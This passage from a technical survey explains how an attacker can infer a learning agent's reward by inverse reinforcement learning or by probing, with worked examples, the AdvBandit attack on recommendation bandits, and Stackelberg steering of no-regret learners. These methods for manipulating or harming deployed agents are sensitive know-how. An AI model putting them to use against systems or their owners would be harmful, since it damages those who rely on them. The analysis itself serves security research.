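If $\Phi$ is zero in every final state, the attacker's estimate of the return is off by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever happens after the start. If every run also starts in the same state, this error is the same for every attack, so the attacker still ranks them correctly. A developer's shaping terms don't always have this form. A penalty for wasted energy, for instance, changes the return by an amount that depends on what the agent does.

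A problem arises if the attacker fits a reward to states and actions alone and then changes where the actions lead. For example, a robot in a hallway can set off for a loading dock or stay where it is, which ends the run with no reward. If it sets off, it gets a reward of 10 for being at the dock one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, setting off is therefore worth 9. The attacker can divert the robot into a dead end. The table compares the true reward with two others that would produce the same behaviour in the undisturbed hallway.

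| Reward | Return if undisturbed | Return after diversion | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for being at the dock (true) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 for setting off, wherever the robot ends up | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 for a trip from the hallway to the dock | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An attacker that settled on the second reward would think the diversion did no harm and look for another attack. The third reward differs from the true one only by shaping on transitions, and it correctly shows that the diversion does harm. The attacker can rule out the second reward by considering only rewards that depend on the state, as long as the true reward is of that kind.

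An attacker that is only another player in a Markov game can make the same mistake. If it behaves normally while recording the victim and then starts to attack, the victim's actions no longer have the effects they had in the recording. A reward fitted to the victim's actions alone may reflect the attacker's old behaviour as well as the victim's objective.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change an agent's choices in a run that goes on forever, because it shifts all returns equally. The constant can matter when an attack cuts a run short, for example by causing a crash. If the victim receives 1 per step, ending early lowers its return, but if it receives −1 per step, ending early raises its return. Where the victim's own choices never affect the length of a run, it would behave the same way under both rewards.

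Recorded behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of the reward, because only the ratio of reward to temperature affects behaviour. An attacker that only wants to cause harm can ignore this, since doubling all the losses leaves their order unchanged. But an attacker that weighs the victim's losses against its own gains, like the driver in the previous section, needs to know how large the losses are.

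### Watching the same goal in different conditions

An attacker can tell immediate reward from future reward by using recordings made under different conditions, but not by collecting more recordings from the same environment. Suppose the attacker also sees a second robot with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5. For this robot, setting off is worth 5 instead of 9 if the reward comes from being at the dock, but still 9 if the reward comes from setting off. At a temperature of 5, it would set off 73% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second, so a modest number of trips would show which case is true.

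Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. If two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant, provided the discount factors or environments differ enough. The observer must solve for two value functions, one for each agent, and has one equation for every combination of state and action. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, that makes 400 equations for 200 unknowns.

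A second environment does not help if it differs from the first in the wrong places. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition for failure: the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same result. For example, a second building with a different canteen but the same hallway and dock would leave the robot's reward as ambiguous as before. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations may be numerically fragile. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

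A deadline can give an observer some of the information that a second environment would. As time runs out, the agent has less future to plan for, so its last choices depend mainly on immediate rewards, while its earlier ones also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can use this difference to identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward does not change over time and the observer knows any final reward given at the deadline. The agent must also be able to reach every state by some common time, and its choice of actions must sufficiently affect how long it spends in each state. Many games have a fixed length, so a deadline is easier to exploit than a change of discount factor. However, the attacker needs many complete episodes, because it has to estimate a separate policy for each time step.

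All these results require agents that act optimally in the conditions where the attacker watches them. A victim that stopped learning before deployment doesn't meet this requirement in a new environment, because it keeps following the policy it learned in the old one. The attacker would instead need to watch several victims trained separately with the same reward, such as one company's robots for different warehouses. If the victim is still learning, the attacker could create the new conditions itself, as attackers do when they probe an opponent to learn its payoffs.

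### Mistakes that look like preferences

The maximum-entropy model allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy $p(R)$.

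Without any assumption about the planner, every reward is consistent with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward altogether. A competent agent with reward $R$ also behaves exactly like an agent that has reward $-R$ and always minimises it. Watching the agent in more environments may not help, since these two agents would behave identically in all of them.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes only a few extra instructions, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Explanations in which the planner ignores the reward can be even simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that it cannot get from behaviour.

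A harm-seeking attacker that confused $R$ with $-R$ would end up helping its victim. But Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring the preferences of humans, whereas the attacker here faces a machine whose developer trained it to maximise a reward. The attacker can safely assume that the training had some success, which rules out the perverse agent.

An agent that performs well overall can still have local failures of competence, which an attacker wants to find. The Go program KataGo, for example, misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones. Someone who knew nothing of Go and assumed that KataGo played well would conclude from its losses that its reward gave little weight to keeping such groups. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore hide the weakness that an adversarial policy exploits, because it attributes blunders to an unusual reward.

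Defenders who apply the method to human attackers face the same difficulty. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) studied six intrusions that professional testers had staged on computers running audit software. From the logs they reconstructed sequences of 7 to 55 actions, such as gaining access, downloading a tool and deleting evidence. They then estimated how much weight each intruder gave to six features, including impact, evasion and sophistication. Six weights are much easier to estimate than a separate reward for every state and action, but the choice of features limits how accurate the result can be.

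Nobody knew the intruders' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi compared two estimation methods with each other and with the known course of each attack. The two methods ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.94 in four cases, 0.82 in one and 0.77 in another, which was not statistically significant. The results also matched the course of the attacks fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the features refer directly to actions. For example, an intruder scores on impact by gaining higher privileges, so one who does this will tend to get a high weight for impact.

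In the shortest of the six attacks, the intruder downloaded a malicious file and left without gaining higher privileges or deleting the file. One of the methods gave this intruder negative weights for impact and evasion. The intruder may not have cared about either, or it may have tried and failed, or run out of time. In either of the last two cases, a defender who relied on the estimate would underestimate what the same intruder might do next time.

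### More than one player

With several agents in the environment, the observer has to explain the victim's choices without knowing what the victim expected the others to do. Consider a car waiting to merge into traffic. Yielding is worth 0. Going is worth 1 if the other driver yields and costs $c$ if the other driver also goes. An observer sees the car yield 80% of the time and assumes a temperature of 1, which makes the expected value of going −1.39. If the car expects the other driver to go with probability $q$, then

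$$(1-q) \cdot 1 - q \cdot c = -1.39.$$

The inferred collision penalty is 3.8 with $q = 0.5$ and 22.9 with $q = 0.1$. The car's behaviour could therefore come from a low penalty combined with an expectation of aggressive drivers, or from a high penalty combined with an expectation of polite ones.

The usual solution is to assume an equilibrium, in which every player responds well to what the others do. The observer can then count how often the other drivers went and use that frequency for $q$. But a game may have several equilibria, and the observer must guess which one the players are in. The observer may also have to infer all the players' rewards at once, unless the game is zero-sum and one reward function determines the other.

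Trained agents may not be in equilibrium with the players around them. Self-play, for example, teaches an agent to expect earlier versions of its opponents. If a developer trained the merging car among aggressive simulated drivers, the right value of $q$ is the one from the simulation, which a roadside observer has never seen. An attacker who doesn't assume equilibrium needs an explicit model of what the victim believes about the other players, and a source of information about those beliefs.

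The discussion so far has assumed that the victim behaves as if nobody were watching. In non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the observer and the observed agent are opponents in the same game, and the observed agent may gain by misleading the observer. For example, it might sometimes take a worse route to suggest a different goal. An observer using the maximum-entropy model would interpret these detours as genuine mistakes. Whether such concealment protects the victim is a separate question, but an attacker cannot assume that a wary opponent's recorded behaviour was not chosen to mislead.

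### AdvBandit

Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, built a complete attack using inverse reinforcement learning. Their victims are contextual bandits, single agents that make a series of choices. In each round, the victim sees a list of numbers describing each option, picks an option and receives a reward. Its choice doesn't affect the next round. Recommendation systems often work this way.

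The attacker, AdvBandit, sits between the victim and its environment. It sees the true descriptions and the victim's choices but not the rewards, and it can alter each number in a description by up to 0.3. It works as follows:

1. It watches the victim for 400 rounds without interfering.
2. It trains a neural network to predict the victim's choices. The network estimates a reward $\hat h(x,a)$ and an uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x,a)$ for each option $a$, given the description $x$.
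3. In a promising round, it picks the option with the lowest estimated reward as its target. It then uses the network to find small changes to the descriptions that should lead the victim to choose the target.
4. Every 100 rounds, it retrains the network on the last 400 rounds, because the victim is still learning and its behaviour shifts.

The network includes the uncertainty because many bandit algorithms deliberately try options that they know little about. The attacker scores each option by

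$$\hat Q(x,a) = \hat h(x,a) + \beta\, \hat\sigma(x,a),$$

converts the scores into probabilities with the maximum-entropy formula, and chooses the network's parameters to maximise the likelihood of the observed choices.

This method suits bandits unusually well. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the agent optimises only immediate reward. This is usually a simplification, but it is accurate for a bandit, so there is no future reward to confuse with immediate reward. The estimate is still ambiguous because the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two terms in $\hat Q$. The attacker cannot easily tell whether the victim picked an option because it expected a high reward or because it was exploring, and could therefore choose the wrong target.

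Telikani and Gandomi tested AdvBandit on restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens and a collection of real and fake news articles. They ran it against five victim algorithms, two of them designed to resist attacks, and compared it with five earlier attacks. Each test ran for 5,000 rounds, and the attacker could usually interfere in 200 of them. Averaged over the three datasets, AdvBandit got R-NeuralUCB, one of the resistant victims, to choose the target in 47% to 55% of cases, depending on how many rounds it could attack, compared with 21% to 33% for the best earlier attack.

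They also measured the victim's regret, which is the total reward it lost over all rounds by not choosing the best option. The following results come from a single experiment with the Yelp data and R-NeuralUCB.

| What the attacker uses to model the victim | Victim's regret | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward and uncertainty (AdvBandit) | 673 | 42% |
| The true reward | 628 | 47% |
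| Inverse Q-learning, another inference method | 468 | 38% |
| A direct copy of the victim's behaviour | 412 | 34% |

The attacker with the true reward did no better than AdvBandit on regret, although more of its attacks succeeded. The difference in regret is about as large as the variation between runs (standard deviations of 52 and 48), so it may be due to chance. It is also plausible that knowing the true reward doesn't help much, because a victim that is still learning acts on its own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward, and AdvBandit models the victim's behaviour.

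AdvBandit's advantage over the direct copy is harder to explain, because in a one-step problem, fitting scores to maximise the likelihood of the observed choices is itself a way of copying the victim's policy. The advantage therefore probably comes from the design of the network, such as its separate estimate of uncertainty, and is weak evidence that attackers should infer rewards in general.

AdvBandit can also succeed in these tests without inferring the reward accurately. In all three datasets, the victim chooses among ten options, one worth 1 and nine worth 0. Any wrong choice does the maximum damage, so an attacker that can predict and change the victim's choice hardly needs to know the reward. A test with options of many different values would show whether AdvBandit can find the most harmful ones.

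Retraining does seem to matter when the victim keeps learning. With a record of 400 rounds, retraining every 50, 100 or 200 rounds gave regrets of 742, 684 and 615 respectively on the Yelp data. But on the film data, retraining every 50 rounds was slightly worse than every 100. Records of 50 or 100 rounds were too short for a good estimate. A record of 800 rounds also did worse than one of 400. Telikani and Gandomi attribute this to outdated observations, though they also retrained less often in that test.

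The size of AdvBandit's advantage over earlier attacks is uncertain. Telikani and Gandomi claim in the text that it causes 2.8 times as much regret, but their table for different numbers of attacked rounds gives 1.3 to 1.9 times. For what appears to be the same test, with Yelp data, R-NeuralUCB and 200 attacked rounds, their tables give AdvBandit's regret as 673, 684, 573 and 393, so it is safer to compare results within one table than between tables.

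It is also unclear whether the attack is entirely reward-free. AdvBandit adjusts its settings according to how well earlier attacks worked. Telikani and Gandomi at one point give the victim's choice of the target as an example of this feedback, which the attacker can observe. Elsewhere they say the feedback measures the victim's regret under the true descriptions, which the attacker could not calculate without the true reward.

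Their theoretical guarantee adds little support because its central condition seems reversed. Under this condition, an attack is feasible when the reward gap between the best option and the target is larger than the maximum shift the permitted changes can produce. But if the gap is 0.9 and the changes can shift it by 0.6, the best option is still ahead by 0.3 after the attack, and a victim with accurate estimates would still choose it. Attacks can succeed in practice because the victim's estimates are inaccurate.

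Telikani and Gandomi leave attacks on multi-agent systems to future work.

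## Learning an opponent's payoffs by probing it

AdvBandit spends its first 400 rounds only watching. An attacker that is also a player can instead choose moves to see how the victim responds, and learn about the victim's payoffs from each response. Most research on such probing assumes a self-interested attacker, which cares about the victim's payoffs only because they determine what the victim will do.

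The usual setting is a repeated game, in which two players face the same choice every round. This is a Markov game with a single state, so each player's payoff in a round depends only on the two actions in that round. Bidding programs in advertising auctions interact in roughly this way.

### Why an attacker would commit

Suppose the attacker chooses between A and B, and the victim between L and R. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first, then the victim's.

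| | Victim plays L | Victim plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Attacker plays B | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |

B never gives the attacker a lower payoff than A, so an attacker that maximizes only its current-round payoff always plays B. A victim that learns from experience will then respond with R, leaving the attacker with a payoff of zero.

The attacker can do better by committing to a mixture, playing A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. The victim then expects $p$ from L and $3(1-p)$ from R, so it prefers L when $p$ exceeds 0.75. While the victim plays L, the attacker earns $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$, so its best commitment is the lowest $p$ at which the victim still plays L. This is $p = 0.75$, which earns the attacker 1.25 if the victim resolves the tie in favour of L. The victim gets 0.75, compared with 3 when the attacker always plays B.

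For games of any size, let $U_\alpha(x,b)$ and $U_\nu(x,b)$ be the expected payoffs of the attacker and the victim when the attacker plays the mixture $x$ and the victim plays $b$. The victim's best responses to $x$ are the actions that maximise $U_\nu(x,b)$. The best-response region of an action is the set of mixtures to which it is a best response. In the example, R's region runs from 0 to 0.75 and L's from 0.75 to 1. The Stackelberg value is the most the attacker can earn by committing,

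$$V = \max_x \; \max_{b \,\in\, \mathrm{BR}(x)} U_\alpha(x,b),$$

and the Stackelberg equilibrium is the mixture and response that achieve it. An attacker that knows the regions can find the equilibrium quickly. For each victim action, it solves a linear program for the best mixture in that action's region, and then it picks the best of the results.

Commitment matters only because the victim adapts. If the victim's policy were frozen at L, the attacker could always play B and earn 2.

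### Opponents that respond at once

An attacker that doesn't know the victim's payoffs doesn't know where the regions are. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gave the first algorithm for finding them. In its model, the leader announces a mixture in each round and observes the follower's best response. In much of this research, the leader is a security agency and the follower is a criminal. Los Angeles International Airport, for example, used a program based on Stackelberg games to decide where to put checkpoints. The mathematics is the same when the attacker leads.

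In the example, the attacker can find the threshold by binary search. It knows that the victim plays R at $p = 0$ and L at $p = 1$. It first tries 0.5 and sees R, so the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 1. It then tries 0.75, where L and R tie exactly. Suppose the victim plays L. The next probes, at 0.625, 0.688, 0.719, 0.734 and 0.742, all get R. After seven probes in total, the attacker knows the threshold lies between 0.742 and 0.75. Each further probe would halve the interval.

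An attacker that has seen the victim answer L at $p = 0.75$ should still not commit to that value. The victim is indifferent between L and R there, so it could switch to R without lowering its own payoff, and the attacker would get nothing. At $p = 0.76$, the attacker's payoff drops from 1.25 to 1.24, but the victim gets 0.76 from L and 0.72 from R, so it prefers L.

With more attacker actions, the boundary between two regions is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The algorithm of Letchford and colleagues first tries random mixtures until it has found a point in every region. It then uses binary search to find as many points on each boundary as the attacker has actions, which is enough to reconstruct the boundary. The random search is the weak part, because if some victim action is a best response to only one mixture in a million, the attacker needs about a million probes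 to find it.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) replaces most of the random search with a check of corners. Best-response regions are convex, so if the victim responds the same way at every corner of an area, it responds that way everywhere inside. This keeps the number of probes manageable if either player has a small, fixed number of actions, but the number of corners grows exponentially when both players have many.

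Peng, Shen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Their proof uses a game in which one victim action is extremely valuable to the attacker but is a best response only when the attacker plays very close to an even mixture of a particular half of its actions. The attacker doesn't know which half, and each probe can test only one. With 20 actions, there are 184,756 possible halves. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) therefore aims for efficient learning only when one player's number of actions is fixed.

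Knowing something about the structure of the game can make the search much shorter. In security games, a leader spreads guards over $n$ targets and a follower attacks one of them. Adding guards to a target always makes it less attractive to the follower, so the leader knows which corner to check. The number of probes then grows only as $n^3$ times the number of digits of precision.

These methods rely on the follower answering honestly. Letchford and colleagues assume either that a new follower arrives in each round or that the follower considers only the current round. In both cases, the follower has no reason to mislead the leader. A follower that looks further ahead could answer as if it had different payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) analyses this possibility. The attacker may also face many different victims. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg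 Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the follower's payoffs can change from round to round, and the leader does not know which sets of payoffs are possible or how often each occurs.

### Opponents that learn

Agents trained by reinforcement learning don't usually jump to the best response. They adjust gradually, on the basis of what has happened so far. A common way to describe such agents without specifying the algorithm is by their regret. If the attacker plays the mixtures $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the victim responds with $y_1, \dots, y_T$, which may also be mixtures, the victim's regret is

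$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_\nu(x_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_\nu(x_t, y_t).$$

Regret is how much more the victim would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever its opponent does. Up to a constant factor, a typical bound over $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$, which is 100 for 10,000 rounds and 1,000 for a million.

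Developers like this guarantee because it holds against any opponent, but it also makes the victim predictable. If the attacker keeps playing one mixed strategy, the victim must play the best response in almost every round or its regret will grow too fast. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that an attacker that knows the payoffs can use this predictability to get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, under mild conditions on the game.

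The attacker now needs a larger safety margin, because a no-regret learner can still make some mistakes. At $p = 0.76$, each round of R adds 0.04 to the victim's regret, so a victim with a regret limit of 100 can play R in up to 2,500 rounds. The table gives the attacker's average payoff if the victim plays R as often as its limit allows.

| Attacker's commitment | Victim's loss from playing R | Average payoff over 10,000 rounds | Average payoff over 1,000,000 rounds |
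|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.75$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $p = 0.76$ | 0.04 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| $p = 0.81$ | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |

In the shorter game, the attacker should move well away from the threshold. In the longer game, 0.76 is the better choice because the victim's mistakes are a smaller share of the total.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, worked out this trade-off in general. They measure the attacker's Stackelberg regret, the difference between $T \cdot V$ and what it earned. If the victim's regret is at most about $f(T)$, an attacker that knows the regions accurately can keep its Stackelberg regret to around $\sqrt{T f(T)}$ by choosing the right margin. With $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, this is $T^{3/4}$, so the average loss per round goes to zero, but slowly. They also proved that in some games no fixed commitment does better against every such victim, even if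 the attacker knows all the payoffs.

### Why no attack works against every no-regret learner

Without knowledge of the payoffs, the attacker has to learn the regions from a victim that may be slow to react. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method achieves this against all no-regret learners. Their proof uses two games that look the same to the attacker. Its actions are now C and D, and it earns nothing from C. From D, it earns 1 if the victim plays L and a small amount, say 0.1, if the victim plays R. The games differ only in the victim's payoffs:

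| | Victim's payoffs for L and R in game 1 | Victim's payoffs for L and R in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays C | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker plays D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In game 1, the victim always prefers R, so the attacker does best by always playing D, which earns 0.1. In game 2, the victim prefers L if the attacker plays C often enough, and the attacker's best commitment is an even mixture of C and D, which earns 0.5.

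Suppose the victim plays R in every round. If the game is game 1, the attacker can earn its 0.1 only by playing D almost always. But R is also the victim's best fixed action against such an attacker in game 2, so the victim has no regret there either. The attacker sees the same responses in both games. If it settles for 0.1 and the game is game 2, it loses 0.4 in every round.

Testing the victim by playing C for a while may not reveal its payoffs. If the attacker plays C in 500 of 10,000 rounds, a victim in game 2 could ignore all 500 tests without any regret, since always playing R would earn it 9,500 and always playing L only 500. Ignoring the tests would cause regret only if they made up more than half of the rounds, and in game 1 the attacker would lose half its income by running that many.

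A victim that always played R would not be a no-regret learner, because it would suffer large losses against an opponent that always played C. Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the victim track how far the attacker has fallen short of 0.1 per round and switch to a standard learning algorithm if the shortfall becomes too large. With this switch, the victim satisfies the no-regret condition against every opponent, and the attacker the victim was designed for almost never triggers it.

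The theorem offers victims only limited reassurance. The victim in the proof is designed for one particular attacker, with knowledge of the attacker's payoffs and of how well its method works. An ordinary training algorithm would not behave this way by accident. The victim also needs low regret only by the end of the game, so it can ignore early tests. If its regret had to stay low throughout, the attacker could start by playing C for a modest number of rounds, and the victim would have to reveal which game it was playing.

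The hard part for the attacker in these games is learning the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the attacker knew which of the two games it was playing, it could steer the victim to the Stackelberg equilibrium.

### How much of the payoffs the attacker needs

The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact payoffs. Zhang and colleagues call two sets of payoffs equivalent if one can be turned into the other by the formula

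$$U'_\nu(a,b) = c\, U_\nu(a,b) + \mu(a),$$

where $c$ is a positive number and $\mu(a)$ can be any number for each attacker action $a$. In other words, the formula may rescale all the victim's payoffs together, and it may add a constant to everything the victim can get against a given attacker action. Neither change affects which response is best. They also multiply the victim's regret by $c$ and do nothing else to it, so a record of play that is consistent with no-regret learning under one set of payoffs is equally consistent under the other. As with rewards inferred from recorded behaviour, the attacker can at best narrow the payoffs down to a class.

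In the game with actions A and B, a single number identifies the class. L is better than R by 1 against A, and R is better than L by 3 against B, so the threshold is $3/(1+3) = 0.75$. Advantages of 2 and 6 would give the same threshold. Once binary search has found the threshold, the attacker knows the ratio of the advantages is 3 to 1, which is all a self-interested attacker needs.

The attacker can also tolerate small errors in the estimate. If the estimated class is wrong by about $g(T)/T$, the attacker can widen its safety margin to cover the error, which keeps its Stackelberg regret at most on the order of $\sqrt{T f(T)} + g(T)$. This result requires that no victim action is a best response only on a boundary, since the attacker could never reliably induce such an action.

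### Learners that give their payoffs away

An attacker that knows something about how the victim updates its behaviour can infer the victim's payoffs from those updates. Zhang and colleagues give two examples.

An ascent learner always shifts its probabilities in a direction that would have earned more against the attacker's last mixture. Suppose a victim with only two actions currently plays L 40% of the time, and the attacker plays $p = 0.5$. L is then worth 0.5 and R is worth 1.5, so the victim will play L less often in the next round. The attacker sees the drop and concludes that R is the best response to 0.5, even though the victim is still far from playing R every time. One probe takes two rounds. In a two-by-two game, the attacker can test both ends of the range and narrow the threshold down to an interval of 0.01 in 18 rounds. If it stops at an interval of width $d$ and uses a margin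 of similar size, its Stackelberg regret is at most on the order of

$$\frac{f(T)}{d} + dT - \log d.$$

The last term comes from the search and is tiny. If the attacker has more actions, a similar approach needs one binary search for every pair of actions. It is an open question whether the approach can work against a victim with more than two actions.

The other example is a learner that uses mirror ascent, a family of algorithms that includes the widely used multiplicative weights method. With multiplicative weights, the ratio between the probabilities of L and R changes in each round according to

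$$\frac{y_{t+1}(L)}{y_{t+1}(R)} = \frac{y_t(L)}{y_t(R)} \, e^{\eta\,[U_\nu(x_t,L) - U_\nu(x_t,R)]},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Say the step size is 0.1 and the victim starts at 50% for each action. After one round of A, it plays L 52.5% of the time. The ratio has risen from 1 to 1.105, and since $\ln(1.105)/0.1$ is 1, the attacker knows that L is better than R by 1 against A. After a round of B, the probability of L falls to 45.0%, and the same calculation gives −3. Two rounds have revealed everything the attacker needs.

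If the updates are noisy, the attacker repeats each of its actions many times and averages the results. To reach an accuracy of $g(T)/T$, it needs a number of rounds proportional to $(T/g(T))^2$, and its Stackelberg regret is then at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{T f(T)} + g(T) + \left(\frac{T}{g(T)}\right)^2.$$

Choosing $g(T) = T^{2/3}$ makes the last two terms equal to $T^{2/3}$. If the victim's regret bound is $\sqrt{T}$, the first term is $T^{3/4}$, which is larger. The attacker's loss therefore grows at the same rate as if it had known the payoffs from the beginning, so keeping the payoffs secret only delays an attacker that knows the victim's update rule.

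These results assume that the attacker sees the victim's action probabilities, not just the actions it takes. A real attacker would usually see only the actions. To detect a change in probability from 40% to 39%, it would need thousands of observed actions at each probability, and the victim would keep changing in the meantime. The attacker must also know the victim's step size and type of mirror ascent, which the victim's owner might not publish.

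### Learners that are slow to forget

If the attacker doesn't know the update rule, it can play the same mixed strategy long enough that a no-regret learner has to settle on its best response. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) uses this to turn any method based on best-response probes into an attack on a learning victim. The attack works against every learner whose regret stays low throughout the game, provided no best-response region is too small, but the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of probes.

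An opponent with a long memory is slow to probe. Fictitious play, for example, best-responds to the average of the attacker's past actions. After 1,000 rounds of A, an attacker that wants to see the response to $p = 0.5$ has to play B for 1,000 rounds. To then see the response to $p = 0.9$, it has to play A for another 8,000. Each large change of mixture takes longer than the last because there is more history to outweigh. Multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms have similarly long memories. Researchers call such learners mean-based, meaning that they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another.

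Binary search for a single threshold avoids most of this delay because its steps keep getting smaller. The delay becomes serious when the attacker has to try many different actions. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which the victim has safe actions that it prefers until one attacker action dominates the history. The attacker learns nothing useful from the safe actions, so it has to make each of its own actions dominate in turn. If the history had to double each time, 20 actions would multiply its length by about a million. They proved that, against one particular mean-based learner, the time needed to approach the Stackelberg value in these games grows exponentially with the number of attacker actions.

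In the same games, the attacker needs only polynomial time against a no-swap-regret learner, which meets the stricter standard that it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. The attacker can also quickly learn the payoffs of learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of rounds, as online gradient descent does, because they have to respond to each new mixed strategy soon after the attacker adopts it.

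A stricter guarantee therefore makes a victim's payoffs easier to learn, but it also limits how much an attacker can gain from knowing them. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the attacker can never average much more than its Stackelberg value. In some games, an attacker that knows the payoffs can earn considerably more from a mean-based learner by exploiting its slow reactions. A developer who chose a slow learner to keep the payoffs secret would be worse off in those games if the payoffs leaked.

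The attacker can also avoid large changes by shifting its average mixture a little at a time and watching for changes in the victim's response. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) describe such an attacker in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*. It looks for a local optimum, a mixture that no small change would improve by much. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions but exponentially with the accuracy required. They proved that the exponential growth is unavoidable against fictitious play, though their proof uses huge games, with at least 100,000 attacker actions for an accuracy of 0.1.

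A local optimum may give the attacker a low payoff. In the game with A and B, the victim plays R at every mixture near $p = 0.3$, so the attacker earns 0 there and no small change helps. This makes $p = 0.3$ a local optimum, even though the attacker could earn almost 1.25 elsewhere. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in security games, every local optimum is as good for the leader as the Stackelberg equilibrium.

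Getting more than the Stackelberg value can be computationally hard even for an attacker that knows the payoffs. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider an attacker that knows both players' payoffs and the victim's exact update rule. It wants the best possible sequence of actions, which may include giving up reward now to influence the victim later. They proved that, for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. The result still holds if the attacker can use mixed strategies.

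Zero-sum games are easier for the attacker. It can play its best response to the victim's current probabilities in every round, and its total payoff will be within the victim's regret bound of the best possible. The hardness result for other games concerns the worst case, and it doesn't rule out an attack that aims only for the Stackelberg value, which is easy to compute once the attacker knows the payoffs.

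### What probing cannot tell a harm-seeking attacker

Zhang and colleagues consider only self-interested attackers, who lose nothing by knowing the payoffs only up to equivalence. This limited knowledge does put a harm-seeking attacker at a disadvantage. The derivation below is not theirs, but it uses only their definition.

In the earlier game with A and B, adding 5 to both of the victim's payoffs against A makes them 6 for L and 5 for R. The victim still prefers L by 1 against A and R by 3 against B, so its threshold is still 0.75. Adding 5 to both payoffs against B instead makes them 5 for L and 8 for R, and the threshold again stays the same. The table shows the victim's payoff in each version when it plays its best response.

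| Victim's payoffs | Attacker always plays B | Attacker plays $p = 0.75$ | Attacker always plays A | Most harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | $p = 0.75$ |
| 5 added against A | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | always B |
| 5 added against B | 8 | 2 | 1 | always A |

The victim responds to every mixture the same way in all three versions, so no series of probes can tell them apart. But the attacker's most harmful choice differs between versions. An attacker that assumed the second version and always played B would leave the victim with a payoff of 8 if the third version were true, when it could have held the victim to 1.

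The reason is visible in the formula for the victim's payoff after the change. If the attacker plays the mixture $x$, the victim's best payoff becomes

$$\max_b U_\nu(x,b) + \sum_a x(a)\,\mu(a).$$

The added sum depends on the attacker's action but not the victim's, so the victim's choices don't reflect it. Because the sum can be arbitrarily large, any attacker action is the most harmful one to always play under some equivalent set of payoffs. Probing alone therefore cannot rule out any of the attacker's actions as the most harmful.

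A self-interested attacker does not have this problem, because $p = 0.75$ gives it a payoff of 1.25 in every version of the game. But it may not know whether it is harming the victim. Compared with always playing B, its commitment lowers the victim's payoff from 3 to 0.75 in the original game, but raises it from 3 to 4.5 in the version where the victim gets the extra 5 when the attacker plays A. A target-behaviour attacker that wants the victim to play L also needs to know only the threshold.

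Knowing the update rule doesn't necessarily help the harm-seeking attacker. If the victim uses multiplicative weights with a known step size, the attacker can work out the exact differences between the victim's payoffs for L and R, but the added constants cancel out of the update. Some other algorithms would reveal them. For example, a simple learner that starts with all its estimates at zero will abandon an action with a payoff of −5 and stick with one with a payoff of 5, even if every alternative has the same payoff.

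Outside knowledge can also narrow the possibilities. If the victim can leave the game for a fixed payoff, its choice shows whether the game is worth more to it than that payoff. If a trading program stops trading whenever the attacker plays A, then A makes trading worse for it than doing nothing. But if the program never stops, the attacker learns only that trading is worth more to it than doing nothing in every case.

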